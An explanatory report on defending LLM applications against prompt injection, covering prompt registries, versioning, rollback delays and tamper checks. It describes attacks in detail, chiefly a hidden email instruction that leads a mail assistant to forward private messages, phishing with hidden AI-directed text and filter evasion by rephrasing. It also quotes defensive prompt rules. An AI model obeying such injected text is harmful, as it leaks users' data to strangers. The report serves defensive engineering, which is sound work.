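# Prompt-injection security operations: versioning prompts, shipping emergency fixes and rolling back in production LLM applications

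## Prompts, prompt injection and what a fix can change

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes which token is likely to come next, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Companies build products on LLMs by writing standing instructions in ordinary language, called the system prompt, which the application gives the model before any user input. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant who answers concisely. Operators, the companies that run these products, edit their system prompts and release the new wording much as they release software.

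Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks, put it first on its list for LLM applications in August 2026, for the third year running, although recorded incidents remain relatively few. A fix is any change meant to stop such an attack. What a fix can achieve depends on where the operator makes it, which in turn depends on what the model receives.

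### What reaches the model on one request

For example, a company might give its employees a mail assistant that summarises incoming mail and can send replies. An employee opens it and asks what came in this morning. This looks like a chat on the screen, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens, which the application assembles anew for each request.

The system prompt usually comes at the start. For the mail assistant, it would cover who the users are, how long a summary should be and when a reply is appropriate. It would also describe the tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model calls them. The mail assistant has one tool that fetches messages and another that sends a reply. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson from the open-model host Hugging Face, shows the same arrangement for agents in general. Agents are models that, like the mail assistant, can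 act through tools.

The employee's question comes next, perhaps inside a template, which is fixed wording with a gap for the user's text. A chat template then joins the pieces and adds markers to show whether each came from the system prompt, the user or the model. The markers are also tokens, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Different models expect different markers, even when they were built from the same base model, and the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse.

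The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it produces a request for the fetching tool. The application runs the tool and adds the text of the morning's emails to the end of the sequence. It then sends the whole sequence through the model again, because the model keeps no memory of the earlier pass. Documents that a search system retrieves enter the sequence the same way. When the model writes its summary, the sequence contains text from the operator, the employee, and the senders of the emails, who could be anyone who knows the employee's address.

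### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as an employee who types something designed to make the mail assistant ignore its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and doesn't need to use the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve the candidate.

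The mail assistant has the same problem with worse consequences. An outsider sends the employee an email containing an instruction for the assistant to forward the employee's private messages to the outsider. When the employee asks for a summary, the application fetches the email and the instruction becomes part of the model's input. If the attack works, the model outputs a call to the sending tool, and the application runs it, sending the messages to someone who has never logged in to anything. Security engineers call a component like this a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its privileges can get it to use them.

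Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules, though *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the two as overlapping. Sending mail is an ordinary part of the assistant's job, so training a model to refuse dangerous topics won't necessarily make it refuse an injected instruction to send mail.

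Attackers already write such emails. The security firm Barracuda described phishing messages that pair a conventional lure for the human reader with hidden text for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. If the employee overlooked the message, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Some assistants can also send email. Anthropic's Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approval if the user allows it, Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reported.

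### Why the model has no reliable boundary

Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's input, so the database engine can never treat the input as a command. David C argues that an LLM has nowhere to enforce this separation, because it only ever predicts the next token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the same word gets the same initial internal representation whether the operator or a stranger wrote it.

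Developers rely on training instead. They teach models an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns, and they rely on the markers to show which text is which. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the markers do this. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles: system prompt, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. They then used the wrapped passages to train probes, which are small classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's internal activations. The wording was identical across roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

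They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers. The style of the text therefore determined the result, and the markers had little effect.

The gardening conversation is one example from one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern with other text and models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. The boundary still has some use. In a separate test, most of the models ignored a plain command planted in a web page in at least 98 of 100 attempts. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist largely by recognising attacks familiar from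 training. If they are right, this protection will weaken as the wording of attacks becomes less familiar.

### Where a fix can go

An operator who learns of the forwarding attack can change the prompt text, a filter, the assistant's tool permissions, the surrounding code or the model.

The prompt text is the easiest part to change. The operator can add a line telling the model to summarise emails and never follow instructions in them, and can mark where each email begins and ends. This creates a new prompt version, which is a saved, unchangeable state of the prompt together with the model and settings it runs with. Some operators keep their versions in a prompt registry, a store from which the running application fetches the current version. They can release a new version by moving a label, which is a name such as "production" that points to one version. Moving the label back returns the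 live system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback.

Rewording a prompt changes how likely an injection is to succeed. Marking outside content makes injection harder, as David C notes, but the model may still follow the email's instructions. Natanzi and Tang call such controls statistical and advise against relying on them as the main defence once a system has private data or external tools. The prompt also affects every summary the assistant produces, so a sentence added to stop one email can change how the assistant handles all the others.

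A filter is a program outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and can block them. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before mail reaches an AI system. The model then reads something closer to what the employee sees, which counters hidden instructions but not visible ones. Attackers can evade a filter that looks for suspicious phrases by continuing to rephrase. Such a filter may catch every static attack, a fixed text written without sight of the defence, and still miss an adaptive attack, which the attacker repeatedly revises in response to how the defended system behaves. Tightening the filter also blocks legitimate mail. For example, an IT department's message about how to instruct the assistant could look a lot like an attack.

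Tool permissions determine what the model's output can cause. If the operator removes the sending tool, no email can make the assistant send anything. A milder restriction is to require the employee's approval before sending, which is the default for Claude's mail feature. David C relays a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strangers may not send mail from the employee's account, so an assistant handling strangers' mail shouldn't be able to either. But this takes away the feature customers wanted, and it doesn't protect the assistant's summaries. Barracuda describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI to add a false urgent task about changing a supplier's payment details, which an assistant with no tools could still show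 to an employee.

The surrounding code can check each action before it happens. Natanzi and Tang prefer such controls wherever the rule can be stated outside the model, because they don't depend on the model reasoning correctly about hostile text. But the right rule can be hard to state. Suppose the operator's code lets the assistant reply only to the person who wrote the email. In the forwarding attack that person is the attacker, and a reply can carry the text of other messages, so the rule permits the theft. A better rule would give the model only the conversation it is answering, though its replies then couldn't draw on anything else in the mailbox. Such code takes longer to write than a sentence in a prompt, and it can enforce only what the programmer thought to forbid.

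Operators usually can't change the model itself, but its provider can retrain it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an automated attacker against a varied group of defending models and using its attacks to harden the new model. The paper calls GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model to date against prompt injection, and says that robustness "remains far from solved". Retraining can improve resistance in every product built on the model at once, which no operator's fix can do. To get a more resistant model, though, the operator of the mail assistant has to wait for a new one or switch to another, and either one changes everything else the assistant does.

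### How ordinary software gets patched

Software makers have a standard routine for security flaws. Someone reports the flaw, and the maintainers reproduce it and trace it to the code that causes it. They write a patch, run regression tests (which check that the change has not broken anything that worked before) and release a new version. A public record then lists the affected versions and the safe one.

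One example, from November 2026, concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program that passes text to a language model. Its CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the international public list of software vulnerabilities, covers versions 2.0 to 2.52.0. The record lists the faulty function, the patch identifier and the recommended upgrade, version 2.53.0. Anyone running 2.47 can see from it that they are exposed and which version to install.

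The flaw was a prompt-injection weakness, classified as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of types of software weakness. So the routine can handle prompt injection, at least when people install the program themselves and its maintainers can identify the function at fault. Neither condition holds for the mail assistant.

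### What prompt injection does to the routine

The routine of triggering a bug, applying a patch and checking that the bug is gone depends on repeatable behaviour. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) cites this "stochastic influence" as a reason to doubt that any foolproof prevention exists. Suppose the forwarding email works on 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. An engineer who tries it twenty times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no leak, and might close the case without having fixed anything. An attacker who sends it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

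It also assumes a known faulty component. In the forwarding attack, the prompt contained no warning, the model followed a stranger's instructions, the permissions allowed sending, and the code put the stranger's text next to the operator's. A change to any of these might have prevented the leak, and none of them need contain a bug in the usual sense. Natanzi and Tang therefore describe such weaknesses as properties of the whole application stack. According to the CWE entry, the weakness can enter during design, implementation, training, configuration, integration or bundling, and the root cause of an indirect injection may need to be classified as a different weakness.

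The last assumption is that the customer can see a version number. In 2026 the security firm Check Point found that ChatGPT's code-running environments could pass data between separate accounts through a shared internal service, which let a stranger's instructions reach another user's session and pull out Gmail data. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported that OpenAI closed the path on its own systems. Customers had nothing to install and no version number to check. Employees using the mail assistant also see no sign on the screen when a new prompt version goes live, which can happen between two of their questions. The operator may have much the same problem with the model, because providers of many leading models change them silently.

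## How prompts are stored, released and rolled back

The operator of the mail assistant has to track which prompt version is running and be able to restore the previous one. Several companies make tools for this, and most public information about the practice comes from their documentation. It is good evidence of what the tools can do, but not of how many operators use them or turn on their safeguards.

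### Prompts in code and prompts in a registry

The simplest place to store a system prompt is the application's source code. The mail assistant's instructions would be in a file beside the functions that fetch and send mail. To change a sentence, an engineer edits the file, a colleague reviews the edit, automated tests run and the company deploys a new release. To undo the change, the company redeploys the old release. If the prompt is stored in a registry instead, the code holds only the prompt's name and a label, so someone can change the wording without editing the code.

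OpenAI once encouraged developers to keep prompts in its online dashboard, which stored the instructions together with the choice of model and the tools, and let developers compare versions and roll back. In June 2026 the company announced that it was dropping these hosted prompts and scheduled the service to shut down on November 30. OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* recommends that developers move the text into their own code, with a named function for each prompt, so that changes go through the same review as the rest of the product.

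*Manage Prompt Lifecycles*, from the open-source AI development platform MLflow, argues the other way. It says that a project often contains many prompts mixed in with other software, and that a single prompt is hard to follow in Git, the usual version-control system for code, because the history covers everything at once. This is a weak argument if each prompt has its own file, because Git can show the history of one file. A better argument is that the person who knows how a prompt should read may be unable to change it without an engineer and a deployment, as Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes at some companies. A security team has the same problem when it wants to add a warning to the mail assistant's prompt and the next release is tomorrow.

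### From a saved draft to the live prompt

Langfuse, an open-source platform for running LLM applications, documents its registry in the most detail. Suppose the operator keeps the mail assistant's prompt there. Version 14 is live, and an engineer wants to add a line telling the model not to follow instructions in emails.

Saving the edit creates version 15 and leaves version 14 unchanged, because Langfuse never edits a version in place. Langfuse automatically moves the "latest" label to version 15, but the application fetches the version labelled "production", which is still 14, so nothing changes for employees.

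The engineer can then try version 15 by hand on a few emails in a test screen, or run it on a stored set of emails and compare its scores with those of version 14. Either code or another model can do the scoring. The engineer can also point a "staging" label at version 15, so that a test copy of the assistant uses it.

To release version 15, someone moves the "production" label to it from version 14, with a few clicks or a single call from a program. If no version carries the label an application requests, the request fails, as Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control* explains. A misspelt label therefore causes an error instead of silently loading the wrong prompt.

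A new prompt takes a little while to reach the application. Langfuse's client library, which runs inside the application, keeps a copy of the prompt in each server's memory and treats it as fresh for 60 seconds by default. The first request after that still gets the old copy while the library fetches the new one in the background, so the application has to request the prompt twice before it gets the new version, according to Langfuse's *I'm not seeing the latest version of my prompt. Why?*.

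The cached copy makes prompts faster to load and lets running servers keep working if Langfuse goes down. An operator can turn caching off, but Langfuse recommends this only outside production. Langfuse's *Caching of Prompts in Client SDKs* reports a test of 1,000 fetches without a cache, which averaged 39 milliseconds, with the slowest taking 410. That delay is small compared with the time a model needs to write a summary, but without the cache every summary would depend on Langfuse being reachable.

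A rollback to version 14 reaches the servers after the same delay.

Other registries follow this pattern with different names and defaults. LangChain's LangSmith has two built-in environments, Staging and Production. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts*, each environment has an ordered history of which version it held and when, and users roll back by picking an entry. Cached copies last longer in LangSmith, 300 seconds by default according to LangChain's *PromptCache*, though a background thread refreshes old ones. An application that needs the current text can skip the cache for a single request.

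MLflow calls its labels aliases and caches them for 60 seconds. The data company Databricks offers the same registry to its customers. The sample code in Databricks' *Use prompts in deployed applications* saves the outgoing version under a second label, "production-previous", before each release, so whoever has to roll back in a hurry doesn't need to work out which version number to restore. However, if saving the old version fails for any reason, the code ignores the error and releases the new version anyway.

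### A release and a rollback, minute by minute

The times in this example are invented, but the delays follow from Langfuse's defaults. The mail assistant runs on two servers, each with its own copy of the prompt. One handles a request every few seconds, and the other is a spare that sometimes goes half an hour without a request. The application fetches the prompt once at the start of each request.

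| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer saves version 15. Version 14 stays live. |
| 10:02 | The engineer runs both versions on 200 stored emails and compares the scores. |
| 10:14 | A project administrator moves the "production" label from version 14 to version 15. |
| 10:15 | The busy server's copy has expired. A last request or two get version 14, and the rest get version 15. |
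| 10:31 | The quiet server receives its first request since 10:05 and answers it with version 14. |
| 10:33 | The quiet server answers its next request with version 15. |
| 10:40 | Employees complain that summaries now leave out ordinary requests, such as a colleague asking for figures by noon. |
| 10:44 | The engineer finds in the logs that every bad summary came from version 15. The administrator moves the label back to version 14. |
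| 10:45 | The busy server returns to version 14. |
| 11:10 | The quiet server answers one more request with version 15. |

The busy server took about a minute each time, but the quiet one was still using version 14 seventeen minutes after the release. If the inbox it summarised at 10:31 contained the attacker's email, the fix did not protect that employee. Langfuse's guide gives a delay of roughly 60 seconds, "on their next fetch", but an idle server's next fetch can come much later and still return the old text. Restarting the servers after an urgent change avoids this, because a restarted server has no copy of the prompt and has to fetch one.

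The time of a request therefore doesn't reliably show which version an employee got. The engineer at 10:44 could trace the complaints only because the application had recorded the version with every request. In Langfuse, the application passes the prompt object with each model call, and Langfuse links the answer to the version that produced it. It also aggregates cost, speed and scores by version. *Production LLM system design*, a chapter from the technical publisher Manning, recommends also logging the model, its parameters and what the filters did. An investigator needs all of these records to establish whether the forwarding email reached version 14 or version 15, and whether a filter checked it first.

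An application can carry a fallback prompt in its own code for when a server starts up and can't reach the prompt registry. Langfuse doesn't link answers from a fallback prompt to any version. Moving a label also doesn't change the fallback, so a server that starts during a registry outage could bring back wording the operator had just replaced. The operator has to update the fallback separately, through an ordinary code release.

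### What a version has to contain

If the operator had also switched the assistant to a newer model that morning, in the application's code, moving the label back would restore the old prompt but keep the new model, a combination nobody had tested.

Besides the prompt text, the assistant's behaviour depends on the exact model identifier, parameters such as temperature (which sets how random the model's choices are), and the tool definitions, which describe what the model can call. It also depends on the retrieval settings, which determine which messages a search gives the model, and on the rules of any filter. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a November 2026 survey, adds permissions and approval policies. If the operator loosened the filter while testing version 15, rolling back the prompt text alone won't restore the stricter filter.

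Registries vary in how much of this list they cover. A Langfuse version can store the model name, parameters and tool definitions with the prompt text, and Langfuse freezes them together. Storing these settings is optional, and the application's code has to read and apply them.

MLflow also lets operators store model settings with a prompt, but according to MLflow's *Prompt Registry*, they can change those settings after creating the version, which makes mistakes easy to fix. Rolling back to version 14 therefore restores the old text with whatever settings a colleague last gave it. Caching can also leave servers running the same version with different settings. When an application requests a version by number, MLflow's client keeps it in memory indefinitely, on the assumption that versions can't change. A server that loaded version 14 before the colleague's edit could keep using the old settings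 until it restarted, while a server started later used the new ones.

Even in Langfuse, the text that reaches the model can change while the version number stays the same. An operator may keep a paragraph that many prompts share, such as a rule about outside content, in a separate prompt that the others reference. If they reference it by label, they all change as soon as someone moves the label. This suits an urgent fix because one edit covers the whole product, but rolling the mail assistant back to version 14 won't restore the old paragraph. The rollback restores it only if version 14 references the paragraph by a fixed version number, and with that kind of reference each prompt has to be updated separately when the paragraph changes.

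*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a "release baseline", an unchangeable list of the exact revision of each prompt, model, tool and policy. Rolling back then means returning to an earlier list. The paper compares five commercial platforms, including Langfuse and LangSmith. All five version prompts, but none has a built-in baseline. Quessadda-Vial is promoting an alternative, which has a working implementation but no reported use in production. Still, the gap is real, since a Langfuse version includes the filter's rules only if the operator adds them. Operators who follow OpenAI's newer advice to keep prompts in code get closer to a baseline without extra work if the tools, filters and model identifier are in the same repository, because one commit then covers them all.

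A baseline can't preserve a model that a provider runs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07. From that day, a prompt version that names this model can't run as saved, so the operator has to choose another model and retest the old wording on it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but sometimes gives only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice where safety or compliance requires it.

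Providers announce when they retire a model, but they can also change one without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for industrial plants. It recommends naming an exact model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded scenarios whenever the model changes. Replaying can reveal that the old prompt now behaves differently, but it can't restore the old model.

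Changing the prompt version can't undo some effects of an attack. According to the survey, restoring an agent's earlier state doesn't reverse its external actions, so messages that the assistant forwarded at 10:31 stay forwarded. If the attacker's email is already in an open conversation, it remains part of the model's input after the label moves, so the operator would also have to end that conversation to contain the attack.

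### Who can change the live prompt

If moving a label changes the product, anyone allowed to move it can change the product. Langfuse lets a project's administrators mark a label such as "production" as protected. Ordinary members can still write new versions and label them "staging", but only administrators and owners can move the protected label, and members can't delete the prompt. As of September 2026, this feature required an enterprise plan or a paid add-on to the Pro plan.

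LangSmith's default is more open. Any user in the workspace with the tagging permission can promote a version to production unless someone switches the prompt to "Owners only" mode. Even then, the person who created the prompt can change and release it alone, because LangSmith automatically makes them an owner. These controls limit who can release a prompt but don't require a second person to review the change. Such review is routine in code repositories, but registry users have to arrange it themselves, for example with an automated check that waits for an administrator's approval.

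Registries can also announce changes. Langfuse can send a Slack message whenever someone saves a version or moves a label, and its enterprise plans include an audit log that records who did what and the full state before and after. LangSmith can notify another system when someone saves a new version, but a program can skip the notification when it saves one. This helps avoid noise, but it also means that the absence of a notification doesn't prove the prompt is unchanged.

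A staged release limits the damage from a bad edit by giving the new version to a few users first. PromptLayer's *Release Labels* offers this for chosen groups, such as a company's own employees. With Langfuse, the application has to split users itself, which it can do by fetching two labels and alternating between them. The survey describes a fuller process at the bank Nubank, with tests before release, a gradual rollout, and new reference results before any move to a new model. Nubank reported using this process in five customer support deployments, but that is evidence about the workflow as a whole. The survey found little that follows a repair through later releases.

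A staged release makes sense for an ordinary wording change, but the decision is harder for a security fix. If the operator had given version 15 to a tenth of employees, a tenth as many people would have complained about missing requests, but the other nine tenths would have kept using the old prompt on emails from strangers. The trial would also have revealed little about whether the fix worked, because few employees receive an attack on a given morning, and those few attacks might have failed under the old prompt too.

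### Checking that the live prompt is the approved one

Access controls govern the official route for changing prompts, but someone might still change one another way, perhaps with a stolen password or directly in the database. An operator can look for such changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a completely different hash.

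MissyLabs' *Prompt drift* describes a detector that hashes the system prompt when a session starts and stores the hash. Before each call to the model, it hashes the prompt again, and if the two hashes differ it can halt, alert the operator or go back to the stored prompt. This catches tampering during a session but not a change made beforehand, because the detector then stores the hash of the altered prompt and later hashes match it.

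The source of the reference hash therefore matters more than how often the program checks. The registry in Waxell's *Prompt Management* stores a hash with every version, which can help show whether a version has changed since it was saved. But if an intruder can save a new version and label it "production", that version gets a correct hash too. To catch this, the operator needs a list of approved hashes somewhere the intruder can't write to, such as the code repository. Each release through the registry would then also need an entry on the list, which would slow releases somewhat.

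A matching hash shows that the prompt is the text someone approved, but not that the approval was wise. The operator would normally hash the prompt before filling in the employee's name or the date, since the finished text differs on every request. The hash covers only the text that went into it, so it doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the system. Akka, a software vendor, gives examples of such changes from its own checks on deployed systems, where someone may have moved a threshold, swapped the model, or switched a filter from blocking attacks to only recording them. If the mail assistant's filter were only recording attacks, the prompt's hash would still match and every malicious email would get through.

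### Speed and control

The case for editing prompts at run time is strong in an emergency. The administrator in the example changed the product at 10:14 and changed it back at 10:44, both without a software release. If the prompt had been stored in code, the second change might have waited for a build and a deployment while employees kept missing requests from their colleagues.

Anyone with access can change a prompt this quickly, including careless people and people who shouldn't have access. NHIMG, an industry group, warns that editing a system prompt changes the product's behaviour without the review a code release would get. The security firm Pillar gives an example close to the mail assistant's in *Unauthorized System Prompt Update/Tampering*, where an unapproved "hotfix" to a live system prompt opens a new route for prompt injection. An intruder with write access doesn't need injection,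 because whatever they write becomes the operator's instructions. In one real case, outsiders reached the stored prompts of Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant.

Neither warning comes with figures on how often this happens, and both come from security firms, but the weakness follows directly from the design. Its severity depends on what the registry controls. If the registry holds only wording, an intruder can make the mail assistant write misleading summaries or tell it to forward messages with the tools it already has. If it also holds the tool definitions, and the application uses whatever it fetches, the intruder may be able to restore a sending tool that the operator had removed.

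This conflicts with the advice to version everything together, which favours storing the tools in the same record as the text. An operator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by listing the expected tools in each prompt version and keeping a fixed list in code of the tools any version may use. The operator can then remove tools through the registry within a minute, but needs a code release to add any that are not on the fixed list.

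## What archives of prompts show about how they change

The history in a prompt registry is private, so researchers who study how operators edit prompts rely on the Git histories of open-source projects, the few prompts that vendors publish, and collections of prompts that outsiders have extracted from commercial products. The mail assistant's operator keeps its prompt in a private registry, so that prompt would appear in these archives only if it leaked.

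### Edits in open-source projects

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is the first empirical study of how prompts change in software that uses LLMs. It covers edits up to August 2024, so it describes early practice. The team began with PromptSet, a collection of 61,448 prompts from 20,598 Python projects on GitHub. Many entries were fragments, so they dropped any shorter than 15 words. They kept only projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity, which left 1,568.

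The researchers extracted the prompts from every version of each prompt-holding file in the Git history and compared each version with the one before. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by hand, and the total came to 1,463 because one changed prompt could contain several kinds of edit. The examples in this table are invented for the mail assistant.

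| Kind of edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30.1% | A new line telling the model not to follow instructions in emails |
| Change of meaning | 25.5% | Summaries of five sentences instead of three |
| Rephrasing | 17.4% | The same rule in plainer words |
| Removal | 8.8% | Deleting a rule about greetings |
| Formatting | 7.9% | Putting the rules in a list |
| Correction | 4.9% | Fixing a typo |
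| Generalisation | 2.3% | Replacing the company's name with a placeholder |
| Restructuring | 2.0% | Moving the tool descriptions to the end |
| Unclear | 1.1% | |

These shares are approximate, because the two researchers' labels overlapped by only 65% on a shared sample. Even so, additions outnumbered removals by more than three to one, a large enough gap to hold despite the disagreement. Of the edits that targeted a particular part of the prompt, 60.4% targeted an instruction or constraint on how to do the task. Developers almost never changed the task itself.

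Developers also wrote down little about their edits. Of 931 commit messages, the notes that accompany a change in Git, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Most of those were no more informative than "Update prompts". Only 62 of the 931, about one in fifteen, gave any detail of what had changed or why. Tafreshipour and colleagues also used a language model to sort the commits by purpose. It labelled 59.7% as new features and 18.9% as bug fixes, but the method is only 51% accurate, so these figures deserve little weight.

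*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found similar habits in 2,608 revisions of skills, which are instruction files that a coding agent loads for particular tasks. In 55% of the revisions, the author added or deleted a strict rule, a conditional rule or a numbered step. Only 0.4% of commit subjects named a model version, so a reader usually can't tell whether a new model was the reason for an edit.

### Published prompts and leaked ones

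Commercial vendors rarely publish their prompt edits. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four volunteer-maintained collections into a set of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic had published 31 of them, with dates, in its release notes. Other people had extracted or reconstructed the remaining 376, and the researchers could not verify that these were complete, accurate or correctly dated.

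One analysis compared successive versions of prompts and counted every word added or removed, so a replaced word counts twice. Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models changed by a mean of 1,319 words per release across 12 releases. A sequence of only leaked Claude prompts from a similar period changed by a mean of 15,049 words per step.

Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked chain as evidence "about instability in the leak record, not direct production change", so they don't read 15,049 as the amount that Anthropic edits. The official record, which has verified dates, shows less than a tenth as much change for the same product family, whereas a leaked file may be partial or altered. If one person extracts only the opening instructions and the next also extracts the tool descriptions, the comparison shows thousands of new words even if the vendor changed nothing.

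This seems right, but 1,319 probably understates all the text that reaches the model. Five Claude models had both a published prompt and a leaked one. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text concerned tools. Four of the five leaked files contained at least 76% of the published text word for word (measured in runs of five words), so they weren't invented. The published chain can't show edits to tool descriptions that Anthropic doesn't publish, and those edits may account for some of the change in the leaked chain.

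Coding agents leave a better record, because researchers can capture the instructions that each release sends to the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers five agents in this way. Claude Code's tool definitions grew from 21,005 characters in the earliest release to 57,346 in the latest. But across the five agents, only 544 of 1,867 release-to-release steps (29%) altered any instruction or tool, and the median edit touched between 0.6% and 2.0% of the text, depending on the agent. Five to ten large rewrites accounted for half of each agent's total editing. An emergency fix of one sentence would be hard to pick out among the hundreds of small edits.

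### Injection defences inside prompts

Patsakis and colleagues also searched the prompts for five defences against attack: telling the model not to reveal its instructions, stating whose instructions take precedence, marking outside text as data, telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in that text, and telling it to refuse jailbreaks. They searched only the longest file of each product type from each vendor.

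Prompts from 35 of the 62 vendors used at least one of the five techniques. Most of the 35 relied only on telling the model not to reveal the prompt. Seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more.

An instruction to keep the prompt secret does nothing against the forwarding attack, because the attacker only needs the assistant to send mail. It doesn't reliably keep the prompt secret either, since most of the collection consists of leaked prompts. So by this count, more than half of the vendors with any defence in the prompt had one that doesn't address injection.

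The figures for individual vendors are less certain. The search matched English phrases, so it could miss a defence in unusual wording, and a partial leak could omit the relevant paragraph. Vendors can also put their defences in filters, tool permissions or code rather than in the prompt, as Natanzi and Tang recommend. The 27 vendors with no match may therefore have good protection that a prompt archive would not show.

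### Stale references and conflicting instructions

Technical debt is the work of fixing a shortcut later, plus the extra work the shortcut causes until then. Prompts accumulate this debt easily. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises a survey of 99 practitioners, which found that developers changed their rules for AI coding tools mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Each new prohibition can go out of date or contradict another instruction.

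Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, describe how this happens. They compiled their list from research papers and vendors' guidelines, so it explains the defects without showing how common each one is. Several entries bear directly on security fixes:

- Developers may copy the same prompt into several files, fix one copy and miss the others.
- They may leave an odd phrase unexplained, and a newcomer who doesn't know its purpose may delete it and bring back the fault it prevented.
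- A prompt may contain instructions that conflict, in which case the model may follow either one or try to satisfy both.

The second of these is especially dangerous for an emergency fix. If the engineer adds a strange-looking sentence to the mail assistant's prompt to stop one attack and commits it with the message "Update prompts", a colleague tidying the prompt a year later will see no reason to keep it.

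Stale references, such as a retired model, a dead web address or a folder that has moved, fall under what Tian and colleagues call misleading or incorrect information. Patsakis and colleagues counted 922 dates, addresses, version numbers and similar details in one leaked Anthropic prompt. Many were repeats, with 753 mentions of models covering only 15 distinct names, and the count includes any detail that could go stale, whether or not it had. Treude and Baltes provide better evidence from instruction files for coding agents, where they flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23% of 356 repositories.

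In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested how outdated instructions affect agents. They took three outdated lines from real projects, gave agents bugs to fix, and ran each task with the line left stale, corrected or deleted. One line named a test folder that had moved, and agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stale line added roughly two tool calls to each run, an increase of a third over runs with the corrected line. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents still fixed the bug almost every time, so anyone who looks only at results would miss the problem, and none of them corrected the file. The other two lines caused no measurable extra work, and agents never used one of them because the tasks didn't require it.

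A stale line in a security rule could do more harm. Suppose the mail assistant's prompt states that a filter has removed hidden text from every email, and the operator later switches to a filter that doesn't. The summaries would look the same as before, but the model would be relying on a false statement about the emails it reads.

Conflicting instructions are easier to find, because both instructions are in the prompt. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided one version of Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks and compared them. One instruction was to "ALWAYS use" a task-list tool, but the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests were to "NEVER use" it. Mason counted four such contradictions. The prompt also repeated the rule about reading a file before editing it in three places, with slightly different wording. The three versions agreed, but an engineer who changed one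 could easily miss the others. A program could have found 20 of the 21 problems that Mason labelled by hand in this prompt.

It is less clear how often edits introduce conflicts. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to flag 205 of their 1,262 changes as suspicious, then read those and confirmed 15. In one, a developer had reduced the size of each chunk of generated code from 400 lines to 150 but left a later sentence asking for the next 400. Patsakis and colleagues found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 files, but they warn that such pairs don't prove a contradiction. A prompt can reasonably ask for short summaries and thorough research.

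For the mail assistant, the fix is most likely to conflict with what the product is meant to do. The new line prohibits the model from following instructions in emails. If an older line tells it to act on requests from colleagues, the model could apply either rule to an email that appears to come from a colleague, and attackers will try to write such emails.

### How many teams version or test their prompts

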